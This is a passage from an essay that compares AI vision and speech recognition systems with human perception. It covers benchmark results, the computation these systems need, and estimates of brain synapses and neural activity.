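| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 1.9 billion | 80.2% |

PEcore had trained on 86 billion image-caption pairs, counting repeats. DINOv3 used about 1.7 billion selected images, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet's training set. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a similar family of networks, scored 78.6 percent. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) estimates that training a smaller version, with about 400 million parameters in its image network, took at least 3e22 FLOP. That is about 3,000 times Carlsmith's figure for training ResNet-152. Robustness adds more to the computation needed for training than to the size of the network that engineers run.

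Networks are still somewhat less accurate on drawings and toys. Volkov and colleagues found that on 410 such pictures, accuracy was 4 points lower than on the full set of single-label pictures for EVA-02, 7 points lower for DINOv3 and 2 points lower for GPT-5.4. Russakovsky's first annotator made no errors of this type. Networks also rely on an object's surroundings. When Volkov's team cropped each picture to its largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91 to 81 percent, partly because the full pictures often had several acceptable answers.

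Some apparent gaps come from the tests themselves. Researchers often build a hard test by collecting images that networks get wrong, which also brings in images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 percent of the labels in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. ImageNetV2 has a milder version of the problem. The best recent networks still lose 6 to 8 points of top-1 accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but at least 4 percent of ImageNetV2's images seem to have wrong labels on top of the rate expected from ImageNet. Wrong labels could therefore explain over half of that loss. They can't explain the drop measured in 2020 by Shankar and colleagues, who had checked the labels.

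Selecting images by human performance can mislead in the other direction. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped pictures until most people could no longer recognise them, and measured how sharply recognition fell at the last step. It fell by 71 percentage points for people and by only 14 for machines, which they took as evidence that human vision uses features the machines lacked. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out that human performance had determined where the cropping stopped. When other researchers used a network's performance instead, recognition fell more for the network than for people.

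### The falling cost of a fixed accuracy

Later networks often reach the same accuracy as earlier ones with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected results from 124 networks tested on ImageNet and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the year, the training compute and the number of training images. They estimated that better methods halved the training compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

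An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate. Networks in their study reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, a halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute much of the difference to the choice of target. Old methods can also reach AlexNet's accuracy with a bit more compute, but they might never reach 88 percent with any realistic amount, so the same kind of calculation at 88 percent gives a halving time of less than a month. A single rate of progress is therefore only a rough guide, and Erdil and Besiroglu's data cannot show whether the rate was constant.

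The computation needed to run a network matters more for comparing machines with brains, and it has fallen somewhat more slowly. In 2019, EfficientNet-B0 slightly exceeded the accuracy of ResNet-50, which was three and a half years older, with about a tenth of the operations per image. The same year, MobileNetV3-Small passed the accuracy of AlexNet, which was seven years older, with about a thirteenth of the operations. These two cases imply that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every one to two years.

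Higher accuracy has still required more computation. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 65 percent of the fall in error between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to better methods. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a very large transformer from 2022, they attribute 34 percent to better methods, 41 percent to more computation and 25 percent to more data.

Copying large networks into small ones may also have limits. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their 1.9-billion-parameter teacher with one of 7 billion, the small network's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, and the network became worse at most tasks that combine pictures with language. They suspect the difference in size was too large for the small network to absorb what the teacher had learned, and suggest training a network of intermediate size first.

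## General visual understanding

Naming the objects in a photograph is a small part of seeing. People also judge how far away things are, follow them as they move, count them, work out how they fit together, and assume that a table continues behind a vase that partly hides it. A classifier that gives each picture one label does none of this. But since about 2023, engineers have built models that answer ordinary-language questions about an image, so a single model can attempt all of these tasks. Comparing such models with people partly answers Zarncke's objection that the visual cortex does much more than label still pictures.

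### An image encoder attached to a language model

A large language model is a transformer that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It represents each token as a list of numbers. A vision-language model gives it images in the same form. *Blink* (2025), a paper on improving these models, describes the usual three parts:

1. A vision encoder, often a vision transformer much like those that label photographs, turns each square of the image into a list of numbers.
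2. A projector, a much smaller network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the converted lists together with the question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 squares. An encoder with about 300 million parameters converts these into 576 lists of numbers, which the language model receives instead of the pixels. The language model has 7 or 13 billion parameters, so nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's parameters were originally part of a text model. If the lists don't record exactly where two lines cross, the language model can't recover that location by reasoning further about them. Some newer models can enlarge part of an image and encode it again.

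### Questions that people find easy

In 2024, Xingyu Fu and colleagues published BLINK, a multiple-choice test unrelated to the paper of the same name above. Its tasks include judging which of two points is nearer, which of two surfaces is darker, and how a camera moved between two views (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024). People get 95.7 percent right, according to Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *BabyVision*. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest model for images, got about 51 percent, while random guessing would have got 38 percent.

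The same year, in *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four leading models even simpler questions, such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, and which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58 percent. The team then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' output and found that it contained enough information to solve the tasks, but the language models were failing to turn that information into correct answers.

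BabyVision tests visual skills that children develop early. Chen and colleagues drew on children's textbooks and developmental tests to write 388 questions that depend as little as possible on reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 11 models in the main comparison, scored 49.7 percent. The team also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. The age comparison is rough because it used only 20 questions and children from one school population.

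The scores varied a good deal between tasks:

| BabyVision task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 26.5% |
| Solving a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |
| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70% |

A newer test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, covers what a scene implies rather than what it plainly shows. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the examples of judging whether two more books would fit on a shelf and which way the wind is blowing when a flag points towards the camera. The test has 522 questions about images and video clips. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every point that human markers listed. People scored 93.1 percent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6, Claude Opus 5.5 44.6,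 and Claude Fable 5.1 40.8.

On BLINK, BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best model got only about half the questions right at first. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, so first scores on new tests could stay low even if models improved between 2024 and 2026. Scores on a fixed test rise quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 33 percent on BabyVision in February 2026, according to Wizwand's *Multimodal Perception on BabyVision*, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, had reached 68.5 percent by June, according to LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard. The jump is large enough that the later model may have had tools the earlier one lacked, such as a program for enlarging parts of the image.

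### The strongest models of late 2026

Elorian published its scores in October 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. The closest thing to a test of easy perception for the newest models is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched in November. As Faisal (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, it has 544 elementary questions on tasks such as counting blocks or reading a sign. They come in groups of four, a question and three variations on it, to check whether a model gets the answer right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got all four right in 92.4 percent of the groups. Some of the questions contain no image, so the score doesn't measure sight alone.

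On practical visual tasks, the improvement within a year or less has been dramatic:

| Task | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5.1: 44.8% | Claude Fable 5.2: 73.4% |
| Spotting mistakes in assembled furniture | Best model of November 2025: 28% | GPT-6 Astra: about 80% |
| Finding items on a crowded computer screen | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 92.7% |
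| Transcribing printed string quartets (1 is perfect) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.19 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.84 |

The chart scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind at 72.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 71.0. OpenAI reported the screen and music results. The furniture test comes from the research group Epoch AI. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that the model is still too slow to guide someone through assembly as they work.

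Gemini 4 also does well at spatial problems. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports 87 percent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes. On Blueprint-Bench 2, in which models draw a floor plan from photographs of a home, Google DeepMind reports similarity scores of 58.6 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 49.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These companies compare their models with one another, not with people, so the results are better evidence of progress than of human-level sight.

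Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reached a similarly mixed conclusion in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not, but their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. The later scores suggest this conclusion may already be too harsh for some tasks, though probably not for the kind of inference that Elorian tests.

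### How far language makes up for weak sight

A model trained on a large amount of text can often guess what a picture shows. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without being given the images. High scores on such tests therefore reflect knowledge as well as visual ability.

Language can also help a model use what it does see. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes a description of a geometric figure, then answers the question from that description. The method improved overall performance but made no significant difference to counting. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, raised its score on BabyVision from 19.5 to 22.2 percent by writing out its reasoning before answering. This gain is small compared with the gap between the model and adults. *BLINK-Twice*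 (2025) offers a likely explanation, which is that reasoning starts from a false premise when the model's first perception of the image is wrong.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent on Elorian's questions at its maximum reasoning effort. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) concludes from this result that more reasoning alone does not produce this ability.

Chen and colleagues think that language causes many of the failures, because a model has to describe a continuous shape in words. In one of their puzzles, three winding lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in sentences, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins. A person follows the line by eye. This explanation fits the scores, since models did best on rotations and logical sequences, which are easy to put into words, and worst on hidden blocks.

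If the only problem were putting answers into words, models that draw their answers should do much better. Image generators were tested on 280 of the questions, adapted so that they could trace a route or circle a difference on the picture. The best of them got 18.3 percent right, and none solved a maze. Image generators differ from vision-language models in other ways, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, it seems likely that the models' perception is weak in itself and that putting it into words makes matters worse.

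### Learning from video

People learn much of what they know about objects by watching them move, and still photographs do not show that movement. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a video model from Meta that learns without labels. During training, the system hides parts of a clip, and the network predicts the features that an encoder would extract from those parts rather than their exact pixels. It therefore does not have to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

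The largest version has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, which would take a person over a century to watch without sleeping. *World Models* (2026) reports that it was 77.3 percent accurate on a test of recognising movements, such as pushing something from left to right. It was much less successful at predicting what a person would do next in kitchen videos, where its five best guesses included the right action about 40 percent of the time.

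The team trained the model to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions, using fewer than 62 additional hours of unlabelled robot video. The arm could then pick up and move objects in places where it had not trained, as long as people supplied intermediate goals.

General-purpose models still perform worse on video than on images. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, people scored 94.1 percent on images and 91.9 percent on video. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 51.3 to 36.5 percent, while GPT-6 Astra dropped only from 55.6 to 51.1 percent.

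### Driverless cars

A machine can sometimes match people at a visual task by using extra hardware and advance preparation in place of some of the computation. Waymo's robotaxis carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, whereas a human driver's brain has to infer depth from two flat images. The cars also carry detailed maps, which give the positions of lanes and traffic lights before the cameras detect them.

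Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars drive safely where they operate, but weaker evidence about how well they see, since they also never get tired, drunk or distracted.

Temporary roadworks are harder, because a map made in advance doesn't show them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Regulators had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May. A June recall of nearly 3,800 cars, mentioned in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), had not ended the problem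 either. Waymo then chose to pause freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The cars may have detected the cones and barriers and still misjudged what to do. Either way, a driver at an unfamiliar closure has to work out from a few cones, a parked truck and some workers which part of the road is still open. This task is more like the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense than like measuring distances, and lidar helps with it much less.

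### Model size and the visual cortex

Visual areas take up roughly a quarter of the human cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons. At Bostrom's 5,000 synapses per neuron, they contain about 2e13 synapses, nearly six times as many as the route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their sizes, so the comparison has to use open ones:

| Job | Model | Parameters | Synapses in the tissue | Synapses per parameter |
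|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | EUPE-ViT-B | 8.6e7 | 3.5e12 | 40,000 |
| Answering questions about images | Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.35e11 | 2e13 | 85 |
| Answering questions about images | Kimi K2.5 | 1e12 | 2e13 | 20 |

Engineered systems use fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but this advantage shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more when the task widens from labelling images to answering questions about them. Part of that change is misleading, because most of a vision-language model's parameters store language and general knowledge. People also use more than their visual cortex to answer a question, so the model can be compared with the whole brain instead. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses for the whole brain, there are 100 to 1,000 synapses for each parameter in Kimi K2.5, still far below the ratio for labelling.

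For computation, the advantage may disappear altogether. Qwen3-VL-235B uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so processing one token takes about 4.4e10 FLOP. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the model processes ten images per second, the rate used earlier for classifiers, the total is:

4.4e10 FLOP × 1,000 tokens × 10 images per second = 4.4e14 FLOP/s

If its neurons fire at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the visual cortex has 2e12 to 2e13 synaptic events per second. Qwen3-VL would therefore perform between 22 and 220 operations per event, whereas EUPE-ViT-B performs at most about one per event along its shorter route. At 100 FLOP per event, the top of Carlsmith's range, the cortex could still perform more total computation than Qwen3-VL. But Qwen3-VL answers only about a fifth of BabyVision's questions correctly, so even if its total were lower, it would not be doing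 the same job with less computation.

V-JEPA 2 needs much less computation. If it divides a clip of 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels into 2,048 blocks, each covering two frames, the formula for transformers gives about 4e12 FLOP. At four frames per second, that is 1e12 FLOP/s, about half the low estimate of synaptic events per second in the visual cortex. An engineered system can thus extract useful information about motion with fairly little computation, though V-JEPA 2 cannot answer questions without a language model attached.

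It is hard to tell how large a model must be to see as well as a person. Within the Qwen3-VL family, increasing the parameters from 4 billion to 235 billion raised the BabyVision score only from 14.6 to 22.2 percent, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion one. Chen and colleagues infer that better designs or training may matter more than size. If so, a model of the present size or smaller might eventually match people, and engineered systems would regain some of their lost advantage. On current evidence, engineered systems' large advantage in parameter count for labelling photographs does not extend to general visual understanding, and no advantage in computation has been demonstrated.

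## Speech recognition

Speech recognition is easier to score than general visual understanding because researchers can count the wrong words in a person's transcript and a machine's. People still understand speech in crowded rooms, over bad telephone lines and in unfamiliar accents, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on the recordings used.

### From sound to text

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes older recognisers as having three parts. An acoustic model turned audio into speech sounds, a pronunciation model turned the sounds into letters, and a language model chose likely word sequences. Around 2005, the best of these systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent.

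Most current recognisers use a single trained network instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, introduced OpenAI's Whisper, which works like this:

1. The front end computes a log-mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds.
2. Two small convolutional layers halve the number of time steps to 50 per second.
3. The encoder, a transformer, processes all the steps in a 30-second window together.
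4. The decoder, a second transformer, writes the text one token at a time, using both the encoder's output and the text it has already written.

Some recognisers use a faster decoder that labels each time step with a piece of text or a blank, then removes the blanks.

The usual score is the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "put the red book on the table" and the machine writes "put red book on the cable now". It missed "the", replaced "table" and added "now", which makes three errors in seven words, or 43 percent. Testers normally ignore punctuation and standardise spelling before counting errors. Radford and colleagues cut the measured error rate by up to half on several test sets just by standardising the text.

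### Deep Speech 2 and the hurried transcribers

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, made one of the first broad claims to match people at speech recognition. It describes a network with 100 million parameters, trained on 11,940 hours of English speech, which Eric Drexler later used in comparing machines with the brain. Assuming the usual 10-millisecond features, the network takes about 33 steps per second of audio, so it needs about 7e9 FLOP per second, not counting its separate language model.

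The team obtained the human scores by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe five-second clips. Two workers transcribed each clip, spending 27 seconds on average, and the team counted the better transcript.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, harder | 13.3% | 12.7% |
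| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| British, Irish, Australian and similar accents | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Indian accents | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Buses, cafes and streets | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The machine matched people on clean read speech but made nearly twice as many errors as they did in real noise. By 2022 the best error rate on the clean audiobooks had fallen to 1.4 percent, although Amodei and colleagues had suspected that a general-purpose recogniser had little room to improve on clean read speech. The human error rate of 5.8 percent must therefore mostly reflect how these workers transcribed, rather than a limit of human hearing.

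Radford and colleagues also point out that the machines had trained on many hours of the same kind of recording used in the test, while the people had no practice with it. The scores therefore compared how well people handled unfamiliar material with how well machines handled familiar material.

### The dispute over telephone calls

Telephone conversations are harder, because people interrupt themselves, mumble and leave words out. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers on two standard collections of calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

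The system combined several networks, trained on 2,000 hours of calls, and then rescored their output with language models. Its convolutional networks had 38 to 85 million parameters each. One of them took 0.15 seconds of a graphics processor's time to process each second of speech, which implies at most about 1e12 FLOP for that network alone.

Microsoft measured human transcription performance by adding the test recordings to its transcription supplier's weekly workload without telling anyone. One person transcribed each segment and another corrected it. IBM's researchers doubted the result and ran their own measurement, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three selected transcribers worked independently, and a fourth checked each one's work. The paper gives the best of the three results.

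| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| People, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best person, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and listened to each recording many times. According to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), they could also hear the whole conversation, whereas Microsoft's transcribers heard isolated segments. That would help most with CallHome, where relatives leave a lot unsaid. Choosing the best transcriber by their score on the test itself slightly overstates human accuracy, but even IBM's worst transcriber, before any checking, had an error rate of 8.7 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system had matched ordinary commercial transcription, but careful listeners were still much more accurate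 on informal calls.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this and found that the machine made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5 percent, against 5.9). But so did the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers (7.7 against 6.0), so those four were probably harder to understand.

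### Whisper

Whisper used far more varied training material, 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Its versions range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. In the largest, about 6.3e8 of these are in the encoder, and each is used once per time step:

6.3e8 parameters × 2 FLOP × 50 steps per second = 6.3e10 FLOP/s

Comparing the time steps with one another and running the decoder bring the total to about 9e10 FLOP/s. The smallest version needs about 1.5e9.

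Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both got 2.7 percent of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. On 13 other sets of recordings, none of which Whisper had trained on, Whisper made about half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human transcription services were better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. A fifth service, which used computer-assisted transcribers, was better by 1.15 points.

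Whisper's error rates on Switchboard and CallHome were 13.8 and 17.6 percent, much higher than those of Microsoft's system six years earlier. Microsoft's system had trained on thousands of hours of similar calls with transcripts in a similar style, so its lower error rates were partly due to specialised training.

### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, in a version with results up to March 2026) compares recognisers on the same recordings of audiobooks, talks, meetings and business calls. Cohere's open model Transcribe is the most accurate on short English clips, with a word error rate of 5.42 percent, followed by Zoom's commercial Scribe v1 at 5.47 percent. Commercial systems lead on long recordings, where ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 has an error rate of 7.3 percent and Transcribe 9.7 percent.

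Later averages are not directly comparable because the leaderboard dropped one of its test sets in May 2026, as *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) notes. The gains reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply that Alibaba's newest recogniser has an error rate of about 1.2 percent on clean audiobooks.

In *Earlybird*, Mahendrakar (2026) tested how small a useful recogniser can be. Earlybird has 29 million parameters and takes up 16.8 megabytes when stored at about four bits per parameter. The table combines the leaderboard's results with Mahendrakar's, which use the same eight test sets but mostly only about 200 clips from each.

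| Recogniser | Parameters | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 | 1 billion | 5.5% |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 | 8 billion | 5.8% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v2 | 0.6 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 24 billion | 6.6% |
| Whisper large v3 | 1.55 billion | 7.4% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 8.0% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 9.7% |
| Earlybird, full precision | 29 million | 11.4% |
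| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 12.0% |

Above about half a billion parameters, a model's size has little to do with its accuracy. Below that, errors rise slowly as models get smaller. Whisper small has less than a sixth of the parameters of Whisper large and makes only slightly more errors on these recordings.

Earlybird also copies people's ability to recognise words before they end. On clean audiobooks, it settles on the right word a median of 90 milliseconds before the speaker finishes it, while the released streaming recognisers that Mahendrakar compared it with do so 90 to 400 milliseconds after. The drawback is that it retracts 1.3 words for every word spoken.

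### Noise, accents and several people talking

Small models lose much more accuracy in bad conditions than their average scores suggest. Earlybird and Whisper base both have an error rate of 2.3 percent on a sample of clean audiobooks. With background chatter at a tenth of the speech's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels), the error rate is 32 percent for Earlybird and 8.9 percent for Whisper base. As with photographs, tests on clean material miss most of the benefit of extra parameters and training data.

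*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on sentences spoken with or without a face mask, in steady noise or pub noise. The listeners did better than both sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and the base version of Whisper. Whisper large did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the sentences came without context and were hard to predict, so the machine could not rely much on guessing.

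Speech recognisers look slightly worse on clinical hearing tests. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured how loud speech had to be, relative to noise, for a listener to get half the words right. The largest Whisper model was "mildly hearing impaired" on unpredictable English sentences and did worse in German. In rooms with echoes, it needed speech at least 5.9 decibels louder than people did, which is nearly four times the power. Some of that gap may arise because people have two ears, while Whisper receives a single audio channel. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the same model could beat listeners with normal hearing on English in a room without echoes. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* similarly places modern recognisers between normal hearing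 and mild impairment.

The result also depends on who the listeners are. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested recognition of Arabic speech at four noise levels. Adding up missing, wrong and extra words gives an error rate of 21 percent for blind listeners, 37 percent for sighted listeners with normal hearing, 44 percent for Whisper and 84 percent for hearing-impaired listeners.

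Accents seem to be less of a problem than they were for Deep Speech 2. In *automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024), Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners on speakers with foreign accents. But good recognisers can still do badly on ordinary telephone calls. *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports error rates for leading open models of around 28 percent on English calls and 43 percent on Hindi calls. Customers were harder to transcribe than agents, who were in quieter offices.

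Speech recognisers that perform similarly on ordinary speech can differ widely on whispered speech. On quiet English dictation, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found almost the same error rate for Zoom's recogniser (7.4 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-Live (7.3 percent). On whispered English, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7 percent, mostly because it left words out, while GPT-Live's rose only to 8.8 percent.

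Several people talking at once is probably the hardest common case. Microsoft's 2016 system assumed one speaker per telephone line, and its error rates for two people who briefly shared someone else's line were 37.5 and 64.7 percent. Whisper large had an error rate of 25.5 percent on recordings of dinner parties. On meetings, its error rate was 16.9 percent with headset microphones and 36.4 percent with a distant one. These results have no human scores to compare with, so they show that the task is hard for machines but not how much better people would do.

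Both human transcribers and speech recognition systems have trouble with rare words. One CallHome conversation repeatedly mentions someone or something called "bentsy". Microsoft's transcribers wrote "bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "benji" ten times. An early version of Whisper tended to output plausible but made-up names for speakers, because many of its training transcripts included names that could not be determined from the audio.

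Familiarity with a speaker still gives people an advantage in extreme cases. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker whom strangers could not understand at all from audio alone. The best of four personal assistants who knew the speaker got 42 percent of the letters wrong, but did significantly better than a recogniser trained for that one speaker.

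### Whether machines mishear as people do

In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise types of music and to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 587 words, with various background sounds mixed in. The network became about as accurate as people at recognising the words, and its accuracy mostly dropped in the same kinds and levels of noise as theirs, although it was not trained on human answers. Its internal layers also predicted brain scans of people's auditory cortex better than a standard model of sound processing did.

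This suggests that much of the human pattern of errors follows from the task and the sounds, and that a machine can reproduce it without copying the brain's parts. However, the comparison covered only average accuracy in each condition, which is weaker evidence of similarity than humans and the machine making the same mistakes on the same words.

In a stricter test, people could barely tell machine transcripts of telephone calls from human ones. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of transcripts, one by a person and one by Microsoft's system, with the errors marked. The visitors picked out the human one in 53 percent of 353 attempts, hardly better than chance. One difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on, a mistake human transcribers rarely made.

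In heavy noise the differences are larger. Patman and Chodroff's listeners tended to write down the fragments they had caught, while Whisper filled the gaps with fluent sentences that were completely wrong. Even at the same error rate, a doctor or a court might well prefer the listener's transcript.

### Knowledge of language

Whisper can fill those gaps because it has learned how English sentences usually go. More than half of the largest version's parameters are in the decoder, which works much like a language model that also receives audio. The contribution of language was easier to measure in Microsoft's system, where replacing simple word statistics with neural language models cut one network's error rate on Switchboard from 8.6 to 6.6 percent without changing how it processed sound.

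Machines look weaker without context. Researchers at UMD Linguistics repeated a classic experiment in which listeners identify single speech sounds in noise, and both networks they tested did worse than people. Part of the machines' success with sentences therefore probably comes from using knowledge of language to make up for poorer recognition of individual sounds.

Adding a larger language model has limited benefits, however. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that versions with 30 billion and 2 billion parameters differ little in transcription, because the audio encoder picks up most of the information needed. The extra billions of parameters in the largest recognisers are therefore mostly irrelevant to a comparison with hearing, though a few hundred million parameters of language knowledge are probably relevant.

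### Recognisers and the auditory cortex

It is hard to say which brain tissue does the same job. Sound reaches the auditory cortex, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, after several stages in the brainstem, and neighbouring areas respond to speech and words. These areas have no agreed outer boundary. If they take up between 3 and 10 percent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which is only a rough assumption, they contain 0.5 to 1.6 billion neurons. Bostrom's 5,000 synapses per neuron and Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second then give the figures in the first row:

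| System | Synapses or parameters | Synaptic events or FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory and speech areas | 2.4e12 to 8e12 | 2.4e11 to 8e12 |
| Whisper large | 1.55e9 | 9e10 |
| Parakeet v2 | 6e8 | 1.5e10 |
| Whisper tiny | 3.9e7 | 1.5e9 |

The tissue has 60,000 to 200,000 synapses for each parameter in Whisper tiny, and 160 to 5,000 synaptic events for each operation the model performs. But Whisper tiny does not recognize speech as well as people do, and neither did the larger base version in Patman and Chodroff's test.

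Whisper large is the better comparison because it matched human listeners in most conditions. The cortical tissue has 1,500 to 5,000 synapses for each Whisper parameter and 3 to 90 synaptic events for each Whisper operation. Whisper therefore needs less computation than the tissue even at one FLOP per event, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and about 300 to 9,000 times less at 100 FLOP per event. Its advantage in computation is more consistent than that of engineered systems in any earlier comparison with the cortex.

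Parakeet may widen the gap. Its encoder takes only 12.5 steps per second of audio, so it needs about a sixth of Whisper large's computation, and it makes fewer errors on the leaderboard. Nobody seems to have compared it with human listeners in noise, where Earlybird's results show that averages can be very misleading.

The auditory and speech areas also recognise voices, follow melodies, pick up emotion and help to separate speakers, so only part of their activity serves transcription. If that part were a tenth, Whisper large's advantage at one FLOP per event would fall to between 0.3 and 9, and the low end would favour the brain. But people also use areas outside the temporal lobe to work out what someone must have said, and including these would increase the biological total. Whisper's decoder does some of that work within its 9e10 FLOP/s. A saving of one or two orders of magnitude in computation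 is plausible for clear speech from one person at a time, but Whisper's results in echoing rooms and at dinner parties do not support extending it to all the speech people can follow.

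## How complicated the designs are

We can measure how complicated a system's design is by the length of the description someone would need to build it, leaving out anything the system learns. For perception systems, this means comparing the engineer's code, including the training instructions, with the genome. This is a better measure than counting parameters and operations, because doubling the number of blocks in a transformer nearly doubles both counts, even though the engineer changes only one number in the code.

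### The length of a transformer's description

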